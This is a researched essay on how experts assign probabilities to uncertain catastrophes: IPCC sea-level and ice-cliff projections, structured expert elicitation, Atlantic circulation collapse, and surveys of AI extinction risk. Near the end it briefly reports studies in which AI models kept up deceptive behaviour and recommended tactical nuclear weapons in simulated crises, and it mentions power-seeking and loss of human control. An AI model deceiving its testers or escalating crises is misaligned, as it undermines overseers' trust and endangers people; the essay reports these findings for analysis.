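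The previous IPCC report's top figure of 88 cm included an allowance for uncertain ice flow in Greenland, while the new figure of 59 cm did not. The IPCC stated that the two reports would have had similar ranges if they had treated uncertainty in the same way. Many news reports missed this, and the lower figure looked like good news.

Rahmstorf estimated how much was missing from the 59 cm figure. Faster ice flow could add 20 cm or more. About 15 cm more was missing because the sea-level figures covered warming only up to 5.2°C, although the same table gave temperatures up to 6.4°C. These additions bring the total to 94 cm. The models had also underestimated the rise since 1961 by about a third, and Rahmstorf concluded that a rise of more than a metre could not be ruled out.

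The German delegation had proposed removing the 3 cm for recent ice flow from the table so that readers would know exactly what it excluded. Nobody else supported this, and the authors said they could not recalculate the range quickly.

The first three IPCC reports had also left rapid ice loss out of their tables, but for a different reason. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) shows that those reports treated a large Antarctic contribution this century as improbable. By 2007, scientists had seen changes in the ice that their models could not explain, so AR4 gave no likelihood at all. Some observers thought this was courageous, while others thought that including some changes in ice flow and excluding the rest would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some planners relied on the table alone,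 although a British assessment in 2009 developed a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning.

### A caveat inside the table

AR5 went back to giving a "likely" range, 52 to 98 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. Both its text and its tables included the caveat that a collapse of Antarctic ice resting on the seabed could add up to several tenths of a metre.

Kopp and colleagues checked how five regional assessments used these numbers without an IPCC author to help interpret them. Four took the "likely" range to have a 90% probability and one took it to have at least 66%. None understood that the sea-level authors had meant about 66%. The difference matters most at the top of the range. If the remaining probability is split evenly, a 90% range leaves a 5% chance that sea level will exceed it, while a 66% range leaves 17%. Four of the five assessments did consider extra Antarctic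 ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as the reason. This small sample suggests that a caveat can have little influence even when printed with the numbers.

### A metre from collapsing cliffs

In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a much higher estimate of Antarctic ice loss in *Nature*. They wanted to explain why sea level was 5 to 20 metres higher about three million years ago, when the world was up to 3°C warmer than today. They proposed that warm air melts the surface of the floating ice shelves around Antarctica, and the meltwater forces open cracks until the shelves break up. This exposes ice cliffs too tall to support their own weight, which collapse and expose more cliffs, a process called marine ice-cliff instability. In their model, Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100.

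DeConto and Pollard's projection depended on the ancient sea level their model had to reproduce. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet* gives their average projection as 64 cm if the ancient sea was 5 to 15 metres higher, and 105 cm if it was 10 to 20 metres higher. In 2019, Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that other processes could explain an ancient rise of up to 15 metres. In 2021, DeConto, Pollard and colleagues revised their treatment of air temperature, which delayed the break-up of the ice shelves. Their projection for this century fell to 50 cm or less, even with collapsing cliffs.

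By then, planners were already using the higher figures. *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025) traces how this happened. In 2017, a US government report introduced an "Extreme" scenario of 2.5 metres by 2100. The scenario was based on a curve that other researchers had fitted to AR5's results and an earlier set of expert judgements. That curve gave a 0.1% chance of a rise above 2.45 metres, and the government report added that collapsing ice cliffs could make such a rise considerably more likely. California, whose high-end figure had been 1.4 metres in 2013, then adopted one of 3.1 metres for San Francisco. The state lowered its high-end figure to 2.0 metres in 2024.

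Lipscomb and colleagues argue that a scientific claim should justify near-term spending only when several independent lines of good evidence support it with at least medium confidence. They would use weaker claims to test plans. For example, a city might build a levee for 1 metre of sea-level rise and make sure it could be reinforced later for 1.5 metres. Under this rule, California would have avoided changing its targets. But in 2007, the rule would have given planners little reason to build for more than AR4's 59 cm, because nobody could yet quantify the missing ice flow with confidence. The rule works best when people can cheaply keep the option of doing more later.

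### Two sets of projections in AR6

AR6 tried to show the uncertain processes without letting them dominate. It calculated several probability distributions for sea level, each based on a different way of estimating ice loss, and reported the range that covered all of them. If one method puts the 83rd percentile at 1 metre and another at 1.6 metres, the combined range extends to 1.6 metres. Readers can therefore see a wide gap between methods, which averaging would hide.

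AR6 gave two sets of sea level projections. The first included only processes that scientists understood with at least medium confidence, and under very high emissions it gave a "likely" rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. The second added a model in which ice cliffs collapse and a survey of experts. AR6 assigned low confidence to this second set and attached no likelihood terms to it. Lipscomb and colleagues give the 95th percentiles as 1.6 metres for the first set and 2.4 metres for the second. In the summary for policymakers, a dashed line showed the high end of the second set as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", an account of how the ice could disappear quickly.

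This is a clear improvement on AR4 because the missing process now has its own line on the graph. The label "low-likelihood" is less successful because it mostly means that nobody knows the likelihood. Kopp and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown whether planners interpret the new format correctly.

### What has happened to the ice cliffs

Research since AR6 has made runaway collapse of ice cliffs this century look less plausible. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) put a more physically realistic description of cliff failure into three models, whereas earlier projections had relied on one model. In their simulations, the ice behind a cliff sped up and thinned, which tended to stabilise the cliff.

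In *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) tested DeConto and Pollard's rule for how fast cliffs collapse. On fast-flowing glaciers, the retreat soon reversed because the ice deformed and the cliffs became lower. The rule also predicted retreat in slow-moving areas where cliffs are already more than 80 metres high, but no such retreat is happening there.

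West Antarctica is still at risk. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration's *Antarctica’s Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025) summarises seven years of work on a glacier that would raise the sea by 65 cm if it collapsed entirely. It considers a full collapse of the glacier unlikely in the next few decades, but can't rule out a general collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet during this century and the next. It also reports that tides pump warm seawater up to 10 km beneath the ice, which most models ignore. *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model*, published in October 2026, included melting caused by such seawater. The model could reproduce nearly three decades of the glacier's retreat only with this melting, and it projected up to 3 cm of sea-level rise from Thwaites by 2100, about twice earlier estimates.

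Three centimetres is far less than the metre that DeConto and Pollard projected for Antarctica, so on balance the worst case for 2100 has become milder. But one omitted process turned out to matter less than people feared and another more, so an incomplete model's errors may not all run in the same direction.

### How structured expert elicitation works

The expert survey in AR6's second set was *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). It used structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. The survey gave more weight to experts who did well on a test.

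Of 31 active ice-sheet researchers invited, 22 took part in two-day workshops in the United States and Britain in early 2018. Each expert estimated how much snowfall, surface melting and ice flow would contribute to sea level from Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica under warming of 2°C and of 5°C by 2100. Because the temperature was fixed, they did not have to guess future emissions or climate sensitivity. For each quantity they gave a median and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the value would fall below the range and a 5% chance that it would fall above.

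The experts also answered 16 test questions from their field, to which the organisers knew or could find the answers. The organisers used these to check whether the experts' ranges were wide enough to contain the truth about as often as they should. In an earlier study, for example, experts were asked to estimate the average gain or loss of ice from Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–2010, a figure few people would know.

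The scoring method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, multiplies two numbers:

- **Statistical accuracy** is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Such an expert's 90% ranges should miss about 1.6 of 16 true values. An expert who missed four, two on each side, would score about 0.4. One who missed eight, four on each side, would score about 0.001. (Both examples assume that the other answers fall evenly around the medians.)
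- **Informativeness** is higher when the ranges are narrower. It varied by less than a factor of three between experts, while accuracy varied by a factor of more than ten million, so accuracy mostly determined the weights.

Bamber and colleagues report in their supplement that they excluded two experts who had misunderstood the questions. Of the other 20, only eight had an accuracy score above the cut-off of 0.01. Two of those eight together received 58% of the weight, and the 12 experts below the cut-off received none. Such results are fairly normal for the method, and they show that people who know a subject well often give ranges that are far too narrow.

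The organisers then used these weights to average the experts' probability distributions, which keeps each expert's range in the combined result. They warned against averaging the percentiles instead. If one expert expects a rise of 0 to 10 cm and another expects 100 to 110 cm, averaging their limits gives 50 to 60 cm, which both experts consider almost impossible.

### What the ice-sheet experts estimated

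| Warming by 2100 | Median from ice sheets | 17th to 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 178 cm |

AR5's corresponding median under very high emissions was 19 cm, with a "likely" range of 6 to 35 cm. Once Bamber and colleagues added the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers, the 95th percentile for the total rise at 5°C exceeded 2 metres. The experts were also less certain than those in a similar study before AR5, so several more years of research had widened the range.

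Part of the upper tail comes from the possibility that several kinds of ice loss are unusually high at the same time. The organisers asked experts, for example, how likely surface melting would be to exceed their 95th percentile if ice flow from Greenland did. If the two were unrelated, the answer would be 5%. Higher answers make extreme totals more probable, and including these connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Standard statistical software often treats extremes as unrelated even when ordinary values move together, which would have hidden this part of the risk.

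### Objections to the ice-sheet estimates

AR6 assigned low confidence to the elicitation because it was unclear how many of the experts had counted on poorly understood processes such as collapsing cliffs. DeConto was one of the 22 participants. The workshops also took place after the alarming 2016 study and before the work that weakened it, so the same experts might give lower estimates today. The elicitation and the cliff model are therefore not fully independent evidence, although both appear in AR6's second set.

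The weights also affect the result. When the calculation left out the connections between processes, giving all 20 experts equal weight produced a median of 81 cm and a 95th percentile of 177 cm at 5°C of warming. Using only the two best scorers produced 51 cm and 130 cm. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) had already defended the earlier study against two critics who proposed combining the experts differently.

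More basically, a good score on Icelandic ice caps may not predict good judgement about Antarctica in 2100. The test does show who understands the limits of their own knowledge, which is useful for any uncertain quantity, but nobody can check whether this skill carries over to an event without precedent. Elicitation can also only measure the experts' ignorance, not remove it. When the organisers asked whether recent changes in West Antarctica came mainly from natural variability or from outside influences such as warming, the experts' answers averaged almost exactly half and half.

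### What AI researchers say

Models could calculate part of the total sea-level rise, and experts estimated the rest. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe rely entirely on expert judgement, usually gathered with less demanding methods than those of the ice-sheet study.

For the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, replied in late 2023. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of these respondents how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

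Other respondents got slightly different questions. One version asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, and the median of 661 answers was 10%. That is twice the median for the general question, even though the narrower event can't be more probable. Another version asked about the next 100 years, and the median of 655 answers was 5%, the same as with no deadline. These inconsistencies suggest that many respondents had no settled probability and came up with one when asked.

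The format of the question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked US college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2% when they responded in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million when they responded as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. AI researchers are presumably more consistent, but very small probabilities are awkward to express in a survey that offers only percentages.

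### Superforecasters and sceptics

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They were selected volunteers, so the tournament has no response rate to compare with a survey's. Over several months they made forecasts, read each other's arguments and revised their answers. The tournament defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median probability that AI would cause it by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The discussions did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

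In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. This time they estimated the probability of "existential catastrophe", which included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. For the period to 2100, the sceptics began with a median of 0.1% and the concerned group with 25%, a 250-fold gap that Lohn cites as a sign of how little agreement there is. After eight weeks of discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

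Part of this disagreement was about timing. When asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics apparently doubted that AI would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe this century, rather than believing that powerful AI would be safe.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
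|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.1% at first, then 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 25% at first, then 20% |

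These figures are all dated, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. Newer surveys mostly ask different questions. For example, the 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues asked about levels of severity, so its results can't be compared directly with estimates of extinction risk. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts looked at why they disagree. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. A group of AI experts may therefore include many people who have never considered one of the main arguments for the risk.

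### Estimates by well-known people

News reports often quote individuals instead, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* did in September 2026. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

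The list mixes different definitions of doom, as Axios points out, and even "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines it as harm to about a tenth of the world's population from which humanity could eventually recover, which excludes extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, has put the probability of catastrophe at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Such estimates still show that some people who know the technology well take the danger seriously. But reporters choose whom to quote, and striking answers are more likely to be published.

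### Asking the language models

Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Each model answered five times at every level of reasoning it offered, and 97% of the replies were usable. At default settings, the median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question were five times as spread out.

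The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the published surveys, so their agreement should not be treated as agreement among 241 experts. The models mentioned polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Newer models agreed with each other more closely, but that may only mean that their training had become more alike.

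The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but the study can't distinguish this from differences in training. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it raised the upper limits of the ranges the models gave. People who ask a chatbot for the risk will therefore tend to hear "about 10%", and may not realise that human experts disagree widely.

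### Combining the answers

A survey's headline estimate also depends on the method used to combine the answers. Suppose nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The table shows the results of three common methods, and how each result changes if one expert changes their mind.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1%, one at 50% | 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
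| The 50% becomes 99% | 1% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| One of the 1% answers becomes 0.001% | 1% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

To calculate the last column, one converts each probability to odds (1% is 1 to 99), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back to a probability.

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's answers are, so a survey that reports only the median can hide a serious warning. The mean is appropriate if each expert is equally likely to have the right probability, and Bamber and colleagues' weighted average works on the same principle. The mean is also the natural choice for calculating an expected loss. But one careless high answer can dominate the mean, while an equally careless low answer hardly affects it.

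The geometric mean of odds gives weight to a tenfold difference between small probabilities, and similar methods have done well in tests on geopolitical forecasts. But one very low answer can halve the result, and a single answer of 0%, which some of the AI researchers gave, makes the combined probability zero.

When experts fall into two camps, any single figure is misleading. Averaging the initial medians of the sceptical and concerned groups gives about 13% using the arithmetic mean and 1.8% using the geometric mean of odds, and neither figure describes what either camp believes. Showing the full range across methods, as AR6 did, would be less misleading. A report could give both medians and explain what the camps disagree about.

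### Whether AI experts can be tested first

AI offers many possible test questions whose answers would be known within months. Organisers could ask experts for 90% ranges for next quarter's benchmark scores, the number of reported AI-enabled cyberattacks, or how often an unreleased model deceives its testers. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a panel of several hundred experts regularly about AI progress, and their answers could be used for such scoring.

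The record so far suggests that both superforecasters and experts would do poorly if their forecasts were tested. Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast how AI would perform on three benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In a 2025 review, the institute found that superforecasters had given the outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

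This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38% to the extent that they based it on an expectation of slow progress. It does not show that the concerned group was right about catastrophe, because AI could advance quickly and still remain under control. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's topics, and the institute found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of extinction risk. Giving more weight to people who did better on short-term questions would therefore probably not have settled the dispute.

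Very small probabilities are also hard to test directly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. This would occur 37% of the time if the forecaster was right, and 90% of the time if the true chance of each event was 0.1%. So even 100 questions would give only weak evidence of whether the estimates were ten times too high. Cooke's method avoids this problem by testing ranges for measurable quantities, so it is better suited to questions about the speed of AI progress or the cost of AI accidents than to a yes-or-no question about extinction.

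Bamber and colleagues fixed the temperature before asking experts about the ice. AI surveys could more easily copy this step, which would separate cause from effect, as the IPCC's 2010 guidance suggests for some severe outcomes. For example, a survey might tell everyone to assume that by 2030 AI systems can do all the work of the best human researchers, and then ask for the chance that humans permanently lose control within ten years.

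## Collapse of the Atlantic circulation: unknown likelihood labelled as low

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is the system of currents that keeps northern Europe mild. The question of whether it will collapse is closer to P(doom) than the question of how far sea levels will rise, because collapse is a yes-or-no event and nobody has a reliable way to calculate its probability. The IPCC long called a collapse this century "very unlikely". In AR6 it stopped giving a probability but still listed abrupt changes in ocean circulation among "low-likelihood outcomes".

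### How the circulation could collapse

In the Atlantic, warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south thousands of metres down. *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* (Keating, 2026) reports an average flow of about 17 million cubic metres per second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv), between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands from 2004 to 2020.

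Climate change warms the northern water and dilutes it with extra rain and meltwater from Greenland, so the water sinks less easily. This weakens the circulation, which then brings less salt from the tropics and leaves the northern water even less salty. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a circulation can have two stable states, one strong and one weak. Once the circulation has shifted to the weak state, restoring the original conditions may not bring the strong one back.

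Scientists know more about the consequences of a collapse than about its likelihood. According to the IPCC, a collapse would very likely cause abrupt regional changes, such as a southward shift of the tropical rain belt, weaker monsoons in Africa and Asia, and a drier Europe. Keating describes a 2025 study of a collapse under medium emissions, in which cold extremes approached -20°C in London and -48°C in Oslo despite global warming. A 2020 study found that arable farming could cease across much of the UK.

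### From "very unlikely" to "medium confidence"

| IPCC report | Collapse before 2100 | Collapse later |
|---|---|---|
| AR4, 2007 | "Very unlikely" | Too early to assess |
| AR5, 2013 | "Very unlikely" | Cannot be excluded if warming is large and sustained |
| Special report on the ocean, 2019 | "Very unlikely" (medium confidence) | "About as likely as not" by 2300 under high emissions |
| AR6, 2021 | "Medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse will occur | No rating in the summary |

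The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) drew on models for its rating, and none of them produced a collapse by 2100. NOAA's *Abrupt Climate Change*, a US government report of the same period, spelled out the inference by stating that no comprehensive model projected a collapse and that one was "therefore" very unlikely. It added that a collapse would require, for example, a circulation far more sensitive than models suggested.

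This is weak evidence for a probability below 10%. Even if 20 models were independent samples of how the ocean might behave, no collapse in any of them would still be compatible with a true probability of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The models are not independent, because many share the same faults. Much research has found that they make the AMOC too stable, and they generally leave out the fresh water from Greenland's melting ice sheet.

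AR6's wording is more cautious but harder to interpret. Keating paraphrases it as "unlikely", which on the IPCC scale means a probability of 0–33%, although AR6 assigned no such range. In AR4, "medium confidence" meant about a 5 in 10 chance of being correct, so a reader who remembered that scale could infer an even chance of collapse, which AR6 does not support either.

The IPCC has also changed its view on whether the AMOC has already weakened. AR5 found no observational evidence of a trend. The 2019 report stated with medium confidence that the AMOC had weakened since 1850–1900, and AR6 reduced this to low confidence. climatetippingpoints.info's *Shutdown* (2023) notes that one article attributed AR5's statement to AR6, and that opponents of mainstream climate science then repeated it without mentioning the later reports.

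### A date for the collapse

In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen published an estimate of when the AMOC would collapse. A system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens looked for these signs in sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870, which they used as a stand-in for the strength of the currents. They then fitted a mathematical model of a system approaching a threshold to these temperatures and extended it into the future.

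The estimated date of collapse was around the middle of this century, with an original 95% range of 2025 to 2095. News outlets warned in headlines of a collapse as early as 2025. Keating gives the range as 2037 to 2109.

Critics objected to each step. Surface temperature is an imperfect measure of a deep circulation, the early records have gaps, and the AMOC may not approach a threshold in the steady way the model assumes. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to different temperature records and indicators and got dates from 2050 to 8065. Niklas Boers, a co-author, told Keating that the AMOC has moved closer to a possible tipping point but that nobody can say when it might tip. Rahmstorf said scientists would need a century of accurate AMOC data, but direct, continuous measurement began only in 2004.

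The Ditlevsens' 95% range therefore described the uncertainty within one model and left out the chance that the model was wrong. Readers could not tell this from the range itself.

### What "collapse before 2100" leaves out

A 2025 study led by Jonathan Baker of the UK's Met Office supported AR6. It examined 34 models under extreme levels of greenhouse gases and fresh water, and in every case Southern Ocean winds kept drawing up deep water, which maintained some circulation. The Guardian's *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century* reported that the study did not rule out a collapse after 2100.

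Baker and colleagues later clarified that by "collapse" they meant a weakening to below 6 Sv. By that standard, an AMOC that had lost half its present strength would not have collapsed. But other researchers use "collapse" for the start of an almost irreversible decline, which may last a century. René van Westen of Utrecht University told Keating that the simulated AMOC might still be at 12 Sv in 2100 and "already collapsing".

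Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues, including van Westen and Rahmstorf, examined model runs that continue past 2100. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research quotes Drijfhout as saying that the deep circulation shuts down in all the high-emission cases and in some of the others. Keating reports a shutdown in 67% of runs under very high emissions, 30% under medium emissions and 25% under low. The two accounts probably cover different sets of runs, since many models stop at 2100.

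Drijfhout and colleagues argued that such numbers no longer fit the label "low-likelihood". But these numbers are not probabilities, because research groups choose which models to run and for how long, and the models share faults. Campaign against Climate Change nevertheless says in *AMOC collapse* that the circulation is "very likely to stop functioning" within the lifetimes of people alive today, their children or their grandchildren.

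The level of warming at which collapse begins may also depend on how fast the world warms. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) puts that level near 2.5°C at projected rates of warming, and the world could reach it around 2060. An earlier estimate was 4°C, with no date.

The geoscientist Klaus Keller had warned about this delay years before. AZoCleantech's *MOC Projections are Deeply Uncertain* quotes him as saying that a probability below 10% was no "all clear", since someone who has just jumped off a cliff is also very unlikely to feel pain in the next few seconds. Surveys about human extinction by 2100 have the same limitation, because people could irrecoverably lose control of AI systems before that date while the worst consequences arrived after it.

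### A 51% weakening and a 50% chance

Projections of how much the circulation will weaken still depend a good deal on the method. In April 2026 Valentin Portmann and colleagues used ocean observations to correct the models' projections. To Vima reports that, under medium emissions, their best method gave a weakening of 51 ± 8% by the end of the century, compared with 32 ± 37% for the uncorrected model average. Much of the difference came from correcting the saltiness of the South Atlantic. An earlier study based on observations, led by Dave Bonan of Caltech, projected a weakening of only 18–43% under medium to high emissions, according to One Stop ESG's *AMOC to Weaken but Unlikely to Collapse*.

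Portmann and colleagues estimated that the AMOC would weaken by 51%. The Irish Times' *Scientists sound alarm as Atlantic current system much more likely to collapse* (2026) presented this as news about the chance of collapse. The inference is reasonable up to a point, because in most models where the circulation halves by 2100, it eventually shuts down. But climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026) warns that readers could confuse the 51% weakening with a 50% chance of shutdown quoted elsewhere. The 50% figure appears to be an expert's judgement, based on this and other recent studies.

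Lohn gives two AI results that people could misread in the same way. In one study, models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. In another, they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Both figures are frequencies within experiments, and Lohn points out that experts still don't know how real crises would develop or how much people would defer to AI.

### A new name for outcomes of unknown probability

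AR6's label "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" covers events whose probability is "not well known" as well as those whose probability is low. The report therefore put a collapse of the AMOC in the same broad category as a climate sensitivity outside the IPCC's "very likely" range. The IPCC had assessed the probability of a sensitivity outside that range as low, at most 10%, but AR6 made no such assessment for an AMOC collapse.

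In November 2025, 65 experts met in Paris to discuss this and related terms, a week before AR7's authors held their first meeting. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, organised the workshop with the IPCC. They published the proceedings, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences*, in July 2026. Participants agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests that the IPCC assessed the likelihood and found it to be low.

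They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" (HIP) for events "whose probability is not well known" but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. They also considered "plausible", but chose "potential" because it fitted existing definitions of risk and did not imply a probability.

The new definition describes the AMOC more accurately, but it no longer covers outcomes whose probability really is low, such as a climate sensitivity far above 5°C. AR7 would need another term for those. Readers could also take "potential" to mean "remote". A related WCRP assessment uses "high-impact unknown-likelihood", which is clumsier but makes it clear that the likelihood is unknown.

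These recommendations are the participants' own, and the proceedings state that they do not reflect IPCC policy. The organisers report that AR7 authors received them enthusiastically at the meeting the following week. But the title of the relevant AR7 chapter, which governments had already agreed, still contains "low-likelihood high impact events". The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential during review, so the public may not learn which term the report uses until it is published.

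### How to talk about tipping points

Workshop participants also suggested that speakers addressing the public start with what people already experience, move quickly to consequences, and avoid abstract doomsday scenarios. For each danger, a speaker could explain what scientists know, what is less certain and what people are doing about it. Sue Escott, who ran the sessions, recommended saying that there is "a very small chance" of an event rather than a "low likelihood", which is consistent with the results of the experiments on "unlikely".

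The summary listed how to respond to "How likely are they to happen?" among the "big unanswered questions". This is a serious gap, because that question is one of the first an audience will ask. The advice to say "a very small chance" does not fill the gap, because nobody has shown that the chance of an AMOC collapse is very small.

In *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), Robert Kopp and colleagues argued that the phrase "tipping point" lumps together very different processes and leads people to confuse policy targets such as 1.5°C with physical thresholds. Tipping points also seem abstract and their timing is deeply uncertain, so Kopp and colleagues thought they were a poor way to motivate action or set goals.

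Several speakers in Paris similarly said that the public and policymakers in their regions paid little attention to tipping points but a great deal to floods, heatwaves and storms. One worried that people who deny climate change could use a possible AMOC collapse as an argument against action. When the organisers asked whether talk of tipping points distracts people and causes fatalism, most participants held up a yellow card, meaning "some agreement".

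Workshop participants redefined the term instead of dropping it. They moved the emphasis from a single point to a "tipping system", a part of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing changes once it crosses a critical threshold. The changes may be abrupt, irreversible on human timescales, or both. This definition still reflects how the AMOC differs from a heatwave, since stopping the warming may come too late to stop the AMOC's collapse.

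There is also some evidence that the idea can get a government's attention. In November 2025 Iceland designated an AMOC collapse a national security concern. But the British government told parliament in 2024 that it had not assessed the effects of one.

Timescales may need the most explanation. A collapse would take decades or perhaps a century, but Escott noted that "abrupt" suggests hours or days to most people. In 2024, about 19% of the news articles that used the AMOC's full name also mentioned *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which an ice age arrives almost at once.

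### Storylines

When scientists can't give a probability, they can still write a storyline, in which they assume an event happens and trace its physical consequences. The workshop recommended following a chain from the tipping system to local weather, then to one sector, then to others, and finally to the ways people could adapt. For the AMOC, researchers might assume a collapse under medium emissions, calculate how Britain's winters would change, and then work out the effects on heating demand, harvests and food imports.

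Storylines let planners find where existing arrangements would fail. They also show differences between possible outcomes that an average would hide. Northern Europe could become warmer if the AMOC holds and much colder if it collapses, so a planner who prepared for the average might be unprepared for either outcome.

The main objection is that a vivid story can make an event seem more probable than it is. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The first group's average estimate was 2.2% and the second's was 3.1%, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen. Adding a cause made the flood easier to imagine, which apparently made it seem more likely.

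Leaving out the probability doesn't prevent this, since readers will supply their own. The workshop's recommendation to contrast worlds with and without a collapse may help, because it gives readers two stories to imagine. It would also help to state at the start that the storyline assumes the event and is not evidence that it will happen.

### Planning without an agreed probability

A planner also can't work out from a storyline how much to spend. Suppose a city could pay $1 billion for better insulation and backup heating, which would prevent $20 billion of damage if the AMOC collapsed. The investment is worthwhile if the chance of collapse is above 5%. If the insulation also saves $0.6 billion in ordinary winters, the net cost is $0.4 billion and the break-even probability falls to 2%. An expert who puts the chance at 3% and one who puts it at 30% would then both recommend the investment.

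Planners call this a low-regret option because it costs little even if the disaster never comes. At the workshop, people working on developing countries cautioned that even modest precautions there can mean more hardship now.

Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret. If the city builds and the AMOC doesn't collapse, its regret is $0.4 billion. If it doesn't build and the AMOC collapses, its regret is $19.6 billion, so under this rule it should build. The rule doesn't require a probability, but its weakness is that the result would be the same even if the chance of collapse were one in a million. The planner could exclude collapse as too improbable to consider, but that is a judgement about probability.

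Marjolijn Haasnoot, an AR7 author, described a third method to the workshop, dynamic adaptive pathways. Planners map out a sequence of measures, work out when each would stop being sufficient, and choose signals that tell them when to move to the next. This works well for gradual sea-level rise, which people can measure. Participants warned that the AMOC can show early-warning signs without then collapsing. A reliable warning could also come too late. If a heating network takes 15 years to build and the warning comes 10 years before the cold, a city that waits for it will finish the network five years late.

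### Whether AI catastrophe can be given a probability

In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe were too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of estimating them. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to use theory, as astronomers use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging such rare events.

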